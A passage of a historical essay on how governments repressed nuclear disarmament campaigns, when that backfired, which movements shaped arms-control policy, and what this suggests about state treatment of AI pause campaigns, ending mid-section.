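Backfire occurs when an act of repression increases support for its target or damages those who ordered it. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist, identifies two conditions for backfire, which the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) summarises. People must see the act as unjust, excessive or disproportionate, and information about it must reach audiences that matter.

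Martin argues that powerful groups have five ways to reduce outrage, which is why most injustices do not backfire. They cover up the act, devalue the target, reinterpret what happened, use official channels that give an appearance of justice, and intimidate or reward the people involved. Opponents can counter each method, for example by exposing the act, defending the target's reputation and refusing to be intimidated.

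Martin's *From Political Jiu-jitsu to the Backfire Dynamic* begins with the shooting in Dili, East Timor, in November 1991, when Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession. Indonesian forces had killed many more people in East Timor since 1975 without a comparable outcry abroad, but this time foreign journalists were present and smuggled out film.

Martin's conditions are useful, but they come close to explaining backfire only after the fact. If nobody protests, one can always conclude that too few people thought the act unjust. The conditions are therefore easier to test when it is clear in advance who the audience is and what information is available to it.

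### Women Strike for Peace in Congress

In 1960, senators damaged SANE by suggesting that communists had joined it, and the House Un-American Activities Committee could do the same to other groups. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) explains that the group's founders, some of whom had left SANE because its leadership was slow and hierarchical, learned from this. They set up their group without dues or membership records that a committee could demand.

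The group also refused to exclude communists, according to The Nation's *Remembering Dagmar Wilson*. That gave up the defence SANE had chosen, but it meant the committee could not accuse the women of failing to enforce their own rule.

The hearings ran from 11 to 13 December 1962. The committee called 14 of the group's leaders, and many other women asked to testify too. Supporters filled the room with babies and strollers, applauded the witnesses and handed them flowers. The first witness, Blanche Posner, told the congressmen that mothers putting breakfast on the table saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 as well as the cereal and milk. On the last day, the committee asked Wilson, the group's founder, whether communists and Nazis could join, and she made it plain that she would not keep them out. New Histories lists the *New York Times* headline, which reported applause and laughter. Another newspaper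 wrote that the "Peace Gals" had made the "Red Hunters" look silly.

Both of Martin's conditions were met, and the committee had created one of them itself by holding a public hearing in front of reporters. The women were also hard to devalue, because most were white, middle-class mothers who wore hats and gloves to demonstrations, and any parent could understand the danger of fallout in milk. Young, bearded men without children would probably have received less sympathy for the same answers.

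After this defeat, the committee later called Wilson, Donna Allen and the journalist Russell Nixon to a closed hearing, which supporters could not attend. The three refused to testify in secret and pleaded not guilty to contempt of Congress, as a photograph in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *HUAC Opposition* (1965) records. A court convicted them, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 1966. The following year the CIA began to infiltrate the group. Ridicule had discredited public questioning but had no effect on secret methods.

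### The sinking of the Rainbow Warrior

In April 1985 Christine Cabon, an agent of France's DGSE, joined Greenpeace's Auckland office under a false name. The organisation was preparing to send its ship, the *Rainbow Warrior*, to protest against French nuclear tests at Moruroa Atoll. Greenpeace's *A beret, a bottle of Beaujolais and a baguette* says that Cabon collected maps and information for other agents and left New Zealand on 24 May.

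Late on 10 July two bombs exploded against the Rainbow Warrior's hull in Auckland harbour, and Fernando Pereira, a photographer, drowned. Bystanders had noticed suspicious activity near the water, and within days New Zealand police arrested Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, DGSE officers posing as a honeymooning Swiss couple. Four more agents had reached Norfolk Island, an Australian territory, and Australian obstruction helped them escape, according to Declassified Australia's *Australia Obstructed Probe into Deadly 'Rainbow Warrior' Bombing* (2025).

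France tried all five of Martin's methods. It denied any involvement, and in August an official inquiry under Bernard Tricot, a senior civil servant, reported that the agents had only been watching Greenpeace. France later told the UN Secretary-General that the protest voyages were "hostile actions", which devalued the victims and reinterpreted the attack. New Zealand complained that France was also threatening its trade with the European Communities.

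The cover-up failed because police in another country held two of the agents and French newspapers kept investigating. In September the defence minister, Charles Hernu, resigned and the government dismissed the head of the DGSE. The prime minister, Laurent Fabius, then admitted on television that DGSE agents had sunk the boat under orders. In November Mafart and Prieur pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced them to ten years for manslaughter and seven for wilful damage.

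New Zealand and France asked UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar to settle their dispute. New Zealand wanted at least $9 million and France offered no more than $4 million, according to his ruling in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. In July 1986 he ordered France to pay $7 million and make a formal and unqualified apology. The agents were to spend at least three years on a remote Pacific atoll under French military custody (The Christian Science Monitor, *New Zealand and France settle Greenpeace dispute*). Both returned to France in less than two years, and in 1990 an arbitration tribunal found that France had broken the agreement. France also compensated Pereira's family and paid Greenpeace more than $8 million (Environment & Society Portal).

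The Rainbow Warrior operation was a disaster for the DGSE. A minister and the agency's head lost their jobs, New Zealand went from ally to opponent, and France paid Greenpeace enough to replace the ship several times over. But only two of the agents ever stood trial, and France continued testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific until 1996, with a pause in the early 1990s.

Much of the French criticism was also about the bungling. A 1985 press report in the CIA's files quotes the opposition politician André Rossinot as saying that lies and discord had been added to "incompetence and incoherence". A French voter could be angry about the scandal and still support the tests, so Martin's condition that people perceive an injustice was met more fully in New Zealand than in France.

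### Repression without backfire

If publicity and harsh treatment were enough to cause a backlash, the Wethersfield case should have caused one. The trial was open, the jury had asked for leniency, and MPs protested the next day. The Spectator's *Smashing a Nut*, published that month, compared the prosecution to a sledgehammer and said it might revive a waning cause. Members of the Committee of 100 and their supporters promptly besieged police stations.

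The revival did not last. Walter, who had every reason to stress resistance, wrote that the sentences weakened the "confidence and courage" of the whole radical wing. The Committee in London planned a mass sit-down for September 1962 but cancelled it when only 4,000 people pledged to take part, against a target of 7,000. Prison was not the only cause, since sit-downs had also lost their novelty and the Committee had just divided itself into a dozen regional bodies. People sympathised with the six, but few sympathisers were willing to risk 18 months in prison.

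In other cases the reaction came too late to help the campaign. Massiter's disclosure caused a row over MI5 nearly two years after the 1983 election, and the Peace Information Center had already closed when its leaders were acquitted. A tactic can therefore achieve an agency's aim even if it later embarrasses the agency.

### What the statistics show

Political scientists consistently find that protest brings more repression, but they disagree about whether repression reduces protest or increases it. Zeineddine (2025), in *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions*, notes that studies have reported that repression increases protest, reduces it, does either depending on its severity, or has no effect. *Repertoires of Resistance and Repression* quotes the political scientist Mark Lichbach, who asked in 1987 why scholars had reported "all possible curves".

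Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *The Dynamic Relationship between Protest and Repression* uses daily data from nine Latin American and African countries between the late 1970s and early 1990s. In most cases where protest led to repression, repression also led to protest, and the reactions were strongest within one to four days. Researchers who add up events by year could easily miss such quick reactions.

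The severity of repression also matters. *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* analyses violence in Chechnya and data from 71 countries. Low and moderate levels of repression increased opposition activity, but beyond a threshold that varied from place to place, the opposition could no longer recruit and collapsed. Prison terms of 18 months are presumably far below that threshold, so on this theory the Committee of 100 should have grown. But the theory concerns armed rebellion, where staying at home may be as dangerous as joining, so it may not apply to British protesters, who could stop without risk.

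Results also depend on whose reactions researchers record. *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty* uses interviews with the same Zimbabweans before and after periods of unrest. Nearby repression made opposition supporters and people without a party more willing to protest, even though they thought protest had become riskier. Seeing such events on social media had little effect. As Martin suggests, access to information matters. After the 2009 protests in Moldova, state violence tended to increase support for the opposition where people could get independent news and to reduce it where censors controlled what they heard.

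Another problem is that governments choose whom to repress. If they mostly target movements that are already growing, repression will appear to have caused the growth. If they target weak groups that are easy to break, it will look more effective than it is. Researchers also have to rely on recorded repression, which leaves out most surveillance and infiltration. The statistics are therefore a better guide to arrests and violence than to the quieter methods agencies used against most nuclear campaigners.

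| Tactic | Response | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful strike and lobbying (Women Strike for Peace, 1961–62) | House committee hearing | Immediate, in front of reporters | Committee ridiculed; it later tried a closed hearing |
| Lawful marches near an election (CND, 1983) | MI5 study of leaders, telephone tap | Massiter, 1985 | No backfire before the election |
| Mass sit-down (Trafalgar Square, 1961) | 1,314 arrests | Immediate | Committee of 100 at its peak |
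| Planned occupation of an airbase (Wethersfield, 1961) | Official Secrets Act trial, prison for 12 or 18 months | Immediate | MPs protested, but the radical wing weakened |
| Disclosure of secrets (Spies for Peace, 1963) | Raids, no charges | Immediate | Government embarrassed; it published details itself |
| Peace camps (Molesworth, 1985) | Overnight eviction; MI5 report to Downing Street | Eviction at once, MI5's letter in 2016 | Missile base went ahead |
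| Damage to weapons (Plowshares, from 1980) | Long prison sentences | Immediate | Small movement continued; policy unchanged |
| Planned voyage to a test zone (*Rainbow Warrior*, 1985) | Infiltration and bombing | Arrests within days, French admission after ten weeks | Minister resigned and France paid compensation, but testing continued |

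## Which movements kept influence

France paid compensation for sinking the *Rainbow Warrior* and lost a minister to resignation, but went on testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific for another decade. A movement can win sympathy and concessions like these without changing the policy it opposes. It has influence only if policy or public opinion would have stayed the same, or changed later, without it. Historians can't observe a Cold War without the protesters, so they have to look at what officials said in private, whether policy moved while the movement was strong, and what else was pushing policy in the same direction.

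A movement can have four kinds of influence: it can change public opinion about a weapon, get governments to negotiate sooner, affect what a treaty bans, or stop a government from building, testing or stationing the weapon. Campaigners usually wanted the last of these, but a government can lose the public argument, open talks and sign a treaty while it continues to deploy the weapon.

The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the strongest claim for the protesters' influence. According to *Confronting the Bomb*, the Wilson Center's account of a talk about his book, he considers public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. He identifies three surges of protest, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and around 1980, and finds that governments pursued arms control more vigorously at each peak.

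Each surge of protest followed something alarming, such as Hiroshima, the hydrogen bomb tests or the new missiles in Europe. The same events could have frightened officials into negotiating, so the coincidence of peaks does not show that the movement influenced them. Two former officials who replied to Wittner accepted his general case but thought he overstated it. David Patterson, who had edited the State Department's published records, called the movement one of several important factors. Stan Riveles, a retired arms negotiator, said that he and his colleagues responded to it daily, but that they also had wide freedom to act and worked to shape public opinion themselves.

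### The test-ban treaty of 1963

Fear of fallout came before the organised movement. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. One of them, the American "Bravo" test of 1954, was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That May President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and suggested that agreeing to stop testing would put the Russians on the spot. SANE did not exist until 1957, so it could not have caused this pressure.

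SANE mattered more in the next stage. In November 1957, 48 prominent Americans signed its newspaper advertisement calling on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it had stopped, and in August Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, calls public concern a key factor in the halt that began that October. It probably was, but Eisenhower made his offer the day after a conference of Eastern and Western scientists finished a report on detecting tests. The scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five. Without that report, officials who wanted to keep testing could have argued that the Soviet Union would cheat without being detected.

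The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. In April 1962 Kennedy approved a series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific, but public fear affected how he carried them out. He wanted them over quickly, with little notice beforehand, and asked whether a photographer might get a picture of the mushroom cloud. According to a record of the meeting quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, everyone except Kennedy seemed to think that radiation in milk "was no real problem".

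Meanwhile, negotiators could not agree on inspections. Instruments can detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, but a small underground one can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for 20 visits a year, then eight to ten. Kennedy was willing to consider five, but Khrushchev never offered more than three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

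A test ban that left out underground tests would not need inspectors. According to Burr and Montford, Washington raised this idea in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. Protest in the West can help explain why Western governments kept making the offer, but it cannot easily explain why Khrushchev accepted it. He had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and he was quarrelling with China. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing.

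Kennedy also had a strategic motive. He feared a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons. His officials hoped that a treaty would press China to abandon its programme, and they considered joint military action with Moscow against it. Kennedy would therefore have wanted a test ban even if nobody had feared fallout, but he would have wanted it to cover underground tests too, since a new nuclear power could use them to develop a bomb. The treaty left those tests out because of the inspection dispute, and fear of fallout helps to explain why governments still thought it worth signing.

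The three powers signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, dropped their opposition on conditions that included continued underground testing. The Pentagon began preparing larger underground tests that month.

The movement therefore probably led to earlier negotiations and helped determine which tests the treaty banned, but it did not slow the arms race. The ban was still worth having. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone.

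### Norman Cousins and the Pugwash scientists

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and SANE's co-chairman, helped change Khrushchev's mind. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee had attacked SANE over communist infiltration. Two years later, when Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to visit Moscow on Vatican business, Kennedy used him as an unofficial envoy and asked him to tell Khrushchev that the president sincerely wanted a test ban.

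Cousins also brought back a warning from a Soviet official named Zhukov, which Secretary of State Dean Rusk recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Zhukov said that Khrushchev had believed three inspections a year would satisfy Washington, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. The confusion came from two informal conversations without an interpreter, in which the American negotiator Arthur Dean believed he had suggested eight to ten.

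In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev, who finally accepted that there had been "an honest misunderstanding" and said that the next move was up to Kennedy. Cousins then proposed a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June and announced new talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators agreed on the treaty about six weeks later.

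Historians rely heavily on Cousins's book for accounts of his conversations with Khrushchev, and Cousins had reason to make the meetings sound decisive. Pietrobon (2016) also used secret White House recordings, and concludes that Cousins played a small part at a pivotal moment. Cousins's influence on the speech is the easiest to establish, because the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote that the State Department would never have proposed it. Kennedy and Khrushchev were also exchanging secret messages through other channels, so they might have reached the same agreement without Cousins, though perhaps not that summer.

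Kennedy then set up a Citizens Committee to win over the Senate, and Cousins ran its campaign. The president needed public support against the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, and the movement already had that support. But SANE had asked for an end to all testing, and Cousins, its best-known leader, was now campaigning for a treaty that allowed underground tests. The treaty also removed the fallout that had alarmed many of the movement's supporters, and the movement shrank.

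British officials tried something similar with the Pugwash conferences of Western and Soviet scientists. According to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020), 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, attended the first conference in 1957. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had resigned from the wartime atomic bomb project, did most of the organising. Wittner used formerly secret files to trace the Foreign Office's changing attitude in *The Political Rehabilitation of Joseph Rotblat* (History News Network). Officials at first thought the conferences were little better than "Communist front gatherings". In 1958 they arranged for a firm supporter of government policy to attend.

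By 1960 the Foreign Office wanted to take over Pugwash. It encouraged a senior government scientist, J. D. Cockcroft, to recruit politically reliable colleagues, and hoped the Royal Society would sponsor British participation so that the existing committee could close. Rotblat resisted officials' suggestions for topics and guests, and in October 1963 one official complained that it was difficult to get him "to pay any attention to what we think". By then the defence ministry had called Pugwash "a very respectable organization", and in 1964 the government gave Rotblat an honour. Pugwash had changed much less than the government, which had become more interested in arms control and thought private conversations with Soviet experts could be useful.

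Wittner credits Pugwash with a key part in the 1963 treaty, but Pugwash's most concrete proposal failed. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference backed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to monitor a ban on underground tests. Khrushchev took up the idea. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that the boxes could not replace inspections because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes, and Kennedy refused to rely on them. British Pugwash (2025) also says that the scientists provided an unofficial channel during the Cuban crisis and prepared a secret approach to Ho Chi Minh in 1967. This is the organisation's own account, and the approach to Ho did not end the war. The evidence that Pugwash was useful as a meeting place is much better than the evidence that it changed the terms of a treaty.

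### The Freeze and President Reagan's change of tone

In the 1980s the White House did not want to work with the Freeze campaign, although its proposal was very popular. In 1982 voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held ballots. Of the more than 18 million votes cast, 60 per cent were in favour (University of Notre Dame, 2025). Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the Freeze. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent.

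Those polls show that people liked the idea, but not how many the campaign had persuaded. Support was already 74 per cent in an April 1982 poll, before the New York rally and most of the ballots. In the same poll, 56 per cent had no opinion about Reagan's disarmament policies. Peterson (2011) argues in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, a study of White House papers, that the recession also turned people against military spending. The campaign's clearest achievement was turning a widely shared but vague preference into votes that politicians had to take into account.

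The White House worked to counter the Freeze. Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies who planned to travel the country speaking against it. David Gergen, the communications director, recalled that many in the administration saw the Freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. Aides proposed using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, whom the Freeze had won over, and one aide called the issue a "public relations goldmine". They also hoped to enlist evangelical Christians, though evangelicals supported the Freeze by about three to one.

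The House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution in the spring of 1983 despite Reagan's opposition, but the Republican Senate defeated a similar one, and Reagan never offered the Soviet Union a freeze. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election. By Peterson's account, the movement had already lost its force. He criticises Wittner for giving it too much credit, arguing that the White House treated the movement as a danger to Reagan's re-election and never seriously considered its proposal.

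But the Freeze did affect what Reagan said about nuclear war. On 17 April 1982, about a month after senators announced a Freeze resolution, he told radio listeners that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so he may well have meant it, but the timing suggests that protest prompted him to say it. Five days later his national security adviser, William Clark, urged the White House to emphasise Reagan's role as a peacemaker. Reagan softened his tone only on nuclear war, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

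Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, argues that words mattered because Soviet intelligence had taken earlier American talk of prevailing in a nuclear war seriously and feared a surprise attack. He also finds that the administration entered new arms talks earlier than it had intended and tried hard to restart them after they broke down in late 1983. These are changes in timing, and they came before Gorbachev took power. Knopf's argument is supported by a private remark Reagan made that autumn, recorded in the memoirs of Secretary of State George Shultz. Reagan said that if arms control remained an issue and things got hotter, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish all nuclear weapons.

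### CND and the cruise missiles

CND had a more immediate goal than the Freeze. It wanted to keep American cruise missiles out of Britain, and it failed. It had helped persuade Labour to support unilateral disarmament, but the Conservatives won the June 1983 election. The first missiles reached Greenham Common that November, three weeks after CND's largest march, and Britain kept its own nuclear weapons.

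The election does not prove that voters wanted the missiles. Peterson notes that people in most Western European countries opposed them, and British voters also had to weigh the economy, the Falklands War and a divided opposition. A government can win a parliamentary election even if most voters oppose it on one weapon. The Freeze's ballots at least let people vote on the nuclear question separately, though the results were not binding. Labour lost again in 1987 and gave up unilateralism two years later, so CND's influence on its main political ally did not last either.

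### Why the missiles left

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the missiles at Greenham. Brookings (2016) reports that the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. An activist writing on openDemocracy attributes the treaty to pressure from the peace movement, and The Nation attributes it to the mass protests.

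The best evidence for this concerns the treaty's content. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if Moscow scrapped all of its SS-20s. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind this "zero option", expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted to win the propaganda battle in Europe. Riveles, the former negotiator, also called it a ploy to win over public opinion. Within weeks Reagan said that European demonstrations had decreased since the offer, according to press reports in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (8 of 16)*.

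The State Department had preferred a plan that let each side keep up to 100 launchers, but Reagan thought "zero" was easier to explain to the public. In July 1982 the American and Soviet negotiators sketched a compromise that would have left some missiles in place, and the White House rejected that too. When Gorbachev accepted zero five years later, the Americans would have found it awkward to reject their own proposal. An offer designed partly to quiet protesters became the basis of a treaty that abolished the missiles, whereas a more conventional offer would probably only have limited them.

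Protest also helped start the talks. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes how, in 1981, West European leaders under pressure from protesters in their own capitals pressed a divided Reagan administration to resume negotiations.

Many of Reagan's admirers credit military strength instead, and The Conversation also describes the treaty as a product of negotiating from strength. They have a good argument against the European protesters, because Moscow would have had much less reason to destroy its missiles if NATO had given up its own in 1983. But strength cannot explain why the Soviet position changed when it did. Knopf points out that four Soviet leaders faced Reagan, and the first three responded with harsh words, higher alert or caution. Soviet military spending never rose to match the American increase, so the buildup did not simply force Moscow to surrender.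 He thinks the buildup helped instead by discrediting the Soviet belief that history was moving in socialism's favour.

Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 fits the dates much better, but the movement may still have influenced him. He said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and anti-war organisations. He was speaking to an American newspaper and had reason to be flattering, but Knopf, who is more cautious than Wittner, also traces many of Gorbachev's ideas to Western research institutes and campaign groups.

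The INF Treaty would have been very unlikely without Gorbachev, who made the political decision to let American inspectors into Soviet missile sites, as Khrushchev had refused to do. Better instruments for detecting cheating explain little of this change. NuclearBan.US, a campaign site, fairly objects that most visible protest had died down long before Reagan signed the treaty. The movement therefore influenced it mainly through offers and ideas from earlier years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when President Trump withdrew.

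### New Zealand's nuclear-free law

New Zealand's anti-nuclear campaigners got the policy they wanted. They started with local councils, and by 1984 some 86 places, home to 61 per cent of the population, had declared themselves nuclear-free, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre, a New Zealand peace organisation. That year Marilyn Waring, a government MP, said she would support an opposition bill to make the whole country nuclear-free, and the prime minister called an early election. Three of the four main parties campaigned on anti-nuclear policies. Labour won under David Lange and barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports.

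The United States responded by shutting New Zealand out of ANZUS, their alliance with Australia, and downgrading the country from ally to friend, as the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* describes. Parliament still made the ban law in June 1987, as Te Papa's *June 1987* (2012) records. French agents had sunk the *Rainbow Warrior* two years earlier, which helped the anti-nuclear cause.

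Even without a mass movement, Lange might have introduced some kind of ban, because his party already favoured one. But Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, says that many and perhaps most New Zealanders wanted both to be nuclear-free and to stay in the alliance. A government that had to choose between the two could have let the ships in. Robie (2017) credits the campaigners behind Lange with forcing him to act.

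Critics of the movement, who disagree with Robie about whether it was good for the country, also consider it influential. Moran, in *The untold story behind New Zealand's ANZUS breakdown*, blames it for creating a "doomsday panic". Sinclair (1998), in *Ideology and the ANZUS Dispute*, argues that New Left ideology drove the movement and contributed to the break with Washington. Moran also reports that in 2007 John Key, the new leader of the conservative National Party, promised to keep the policy.

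New Zealand is the strongest case of a movement influencing deployment, but its result was also the easiest to achieve. The country had no nuclear weapons to give up, and its parliament could act without Soviet agreement. It accepted the loss of its main alliance, but no nuclear power had to dismantle any warheads.

### What the influential movements had in common

Some campaigns in the table failed despite having most of the advantages usually credited for a movement's success: broad support, expert allies, a limited demand and friends in government.

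| Campaign | Broad support | Expert allies | Limited demand | Friends in government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on atmospheric tests, to 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The president | Treaty |
| Ban on all tests, to 1963 | Yes | Yes | Fairly | The president | No agreement |
| US Freeze, 1980–84 | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Members of Congress | Never offered to Moscow |
| CND against cruise missiles, 1980–83 | Yes | Some | Yes, beside a larger one | None in the cabinet | Missiles arrived |
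| Scientists' boycott of missile defence, 1985–86 | No | Yes | Yes | A few in Congress | Programme continued |
| New Zealand, to 1987 | Yes | Some | Yes | The governing party | Law |

CND is the clearest evidence that a movement needs more than a large number of supporters. The government could wait until the next election, which it won. Mass support was more useful in New Zealand, where several parties competed for anti-nuclear votes.

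Experts gave campaigners credibility on technical questions, but officials had experts too. Many of the country's most qualified scientists refused money for Reagan's missile defence plan, and the research went ahead with others. Pugwash's black-box proposal failed because Kennedy's science adviser, who wanted a test ban, doubted that the boxes would work.

The Freeze was easy to support because its limited demand sounded moderate to voters. Forsberg had expected most Americans to back a halt that bound both superpowers, and they did. But the demand was unacceptable to Reagan because it would have halted every new weapon he wanted to build.

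Allies in government come closest to being necessary, since both clear successes had them, but they were not sufficient. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, would have preferred to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections with Khrushchev and faced opposition from their own generals. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it three years later.

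The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests and the ban on all nuclear tests had the same supporters, experts and president. Only the atmospheric ban was acceptable to the people who could block it, because Khrushchev did not have to admit inspectors and the Joint Chiefs could keep testing underground. Nobody outside New Zealand could block its antinuclear law, although Washington could punish the country for it. These cases suggest that a movement's influence depends as much on who can veto its demand as on how many people support it. However, historians have only a handful of such cases and chose them knowing how they ended, so the pattern may not hold in general.

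## Does the nuclear record predict how AI pause campaigns will be treated?

Any limit on AI needs the consent of officials who believe they are racing a rival, and the nuclear campaigns show how such officials have treated people who got in their way. To expect the same for AI pause campaigns is to argue by analogy. The argument has four premises:

1. Security agencies acted against campaigns that threatened a programme their government considered vital against a rival.
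2. The US government now considers frontier AI vital in that way.
3. Agencies still have the powers and incentives they had then.
4. Pause campaigns threaten the AI programme.

If all four premises hold, agencies will probably act against pause campaigns, but the likelihood depends on the type of action. In the nuclear cases, agencies routinely opened files and placed informants in many groups, but prosecutors seldom brought serious charges against peaceful campaigners, and only one government blew up a ship. The premises may therefore justify confidence that agencies will open files on pause campaigns, but very little confidence that they will do anything worse.

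### Did the threat cause the response?

Officials often acted against nuclear campaigns, but the record does not show that they did so because the campaigns threatened a vital programme. Britain's Special Demonstration Squad infiltrated more than 1,000 groups, most of which had no connection with nuclear weapons, and Special Branch reported on a youth meeting in Haringey that posed no threat. Agencies watched many kinds of movement that officials found troublesome. This breadth makes surveillance of pause groups more likely, because the forecast does not depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons, but it weakens the argument that pause groups will be treated differently from other movements.

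The strategic stakes better explain the harshest responses. The Wethersfield six went to prison under the Official Secrets Act because they planned to ground armed aircraft, and France sank the *Rainbow Warrior* to protect its tests. But historians find their cases by looking for files, and nobody has a list of campaigns that threatened a vital programme but drew no response from agencies. The record therefore cannot show how often such a threat leads to a response.

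American opponents of nuclear power may be the better comparison for AI pause campaigns. Private companies owned most of the reactors, and companies and state police did more of the surveillance than national agencies did.

### The race with China

The White House wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", a line quoted in Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Pentagon in a January 2026 memorandum to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its operators intend, so Hegseth was rejecting the pause campaigners' main argument. The administration has also committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which brings AI into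 scientific research at over 15 federal agencies, according to *AI* (2026), a monthly report by the law firm Mintz.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on ownership. Governments built the bomb and kept its details secret by law, whereas private companies develop frontier AI, and officials are sometimes at odds with them. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over a July intrusion involving the company's evaluation of its own models. A prosecutor investigating a developer has little reason to treat its critics as enemies of the state.

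In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Department of War issued a notice under a law that lets agencies exclude suppliers they consider security risks, and Anthropic challenged it in court. The dispute is evidence that officials do not simply protect the industry. But it resembles Donald Hicks's threat to the physicists, since the department used its purchasing power against a supplier that wanted limits on the use of its products.

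Support for limits also reaches further into the establishment than it did in most of the nuclear cases. Susan Rice and Admiral Mike Mullen signed the superintelligence statement, and members of Congress have proposed a ban. Former officials also opposed nuclear policies, including the retired NATO officers in Generals for Peace, but their involvement did not stop governments from suspecting the movement. Support from developers is newer. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after proof of adequate safeguards. Their proposal is not a pause, since development would continue up to each limit, but a president who calls all talk of limits treason would now also be accusing the head of a leading American AI company.

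### Looser rules and cheaper monitoring

The legal powers remain, and some are wider. Since 2008 the FBI has been able to open an assessment without any factual basis, and NSPM-7 directs investigators to particular targets. The larger change is that surveillance takes much less work. The CIA's CHAOS programme, which had 52 staff by the end, indexed about 300,000 people and organisations in six years. Today an agency can buy location records and search millions of posts by computer.

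In a brief supporting Anthropic, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that agencies buy Americans' sensitive data in bulk from commercial brokers, and that AI lets them track movements, monitor speech and profile individuals on a large scale. They say no statute stops an agency from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Both groups campaign on privacy, but anyone can check whether the law has this gap. The FBI has also looked for AI tools to flag Americans before they act, according to documents described by Reason.

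*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called the idea that his department wanted to spy on Americans "crazy" and said the department was "not the FBI". He may be right about the Pentagon, but the nuclear cases mostly concern agencies with domestic duties, so his assurance addresses little of the problem.

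Cheaper monitoring lets agencies watch more people, but it does not make them much better at finding the dangerous ones. In the earlier example of a march of 200,000 people, 200 of them dangerous, a computer that judged 99% of people correctly would flag 198 dangerous marchers and 1,998 harmless ones. The agency would then have files on about ten harmless people for every dangerous one.

The press is a stronger check on security agencies than it was. Analysts in Philadelphia circulated their bulletin on data centers in December 2025, and Sledge and Biddle published it the following June. MI5's letter to Downing Street about the Molesworth camps became public only after 31 years. An abuse backfires only if people learn about it while they still care, so quick leaks should make officials more cautious. Courts protect defendants in open trials better than they protect people on whom agencies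 keep secret files. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had intercepted their communications, which is very hard to do when the programme is secret.

### How much pause campaigns threaten

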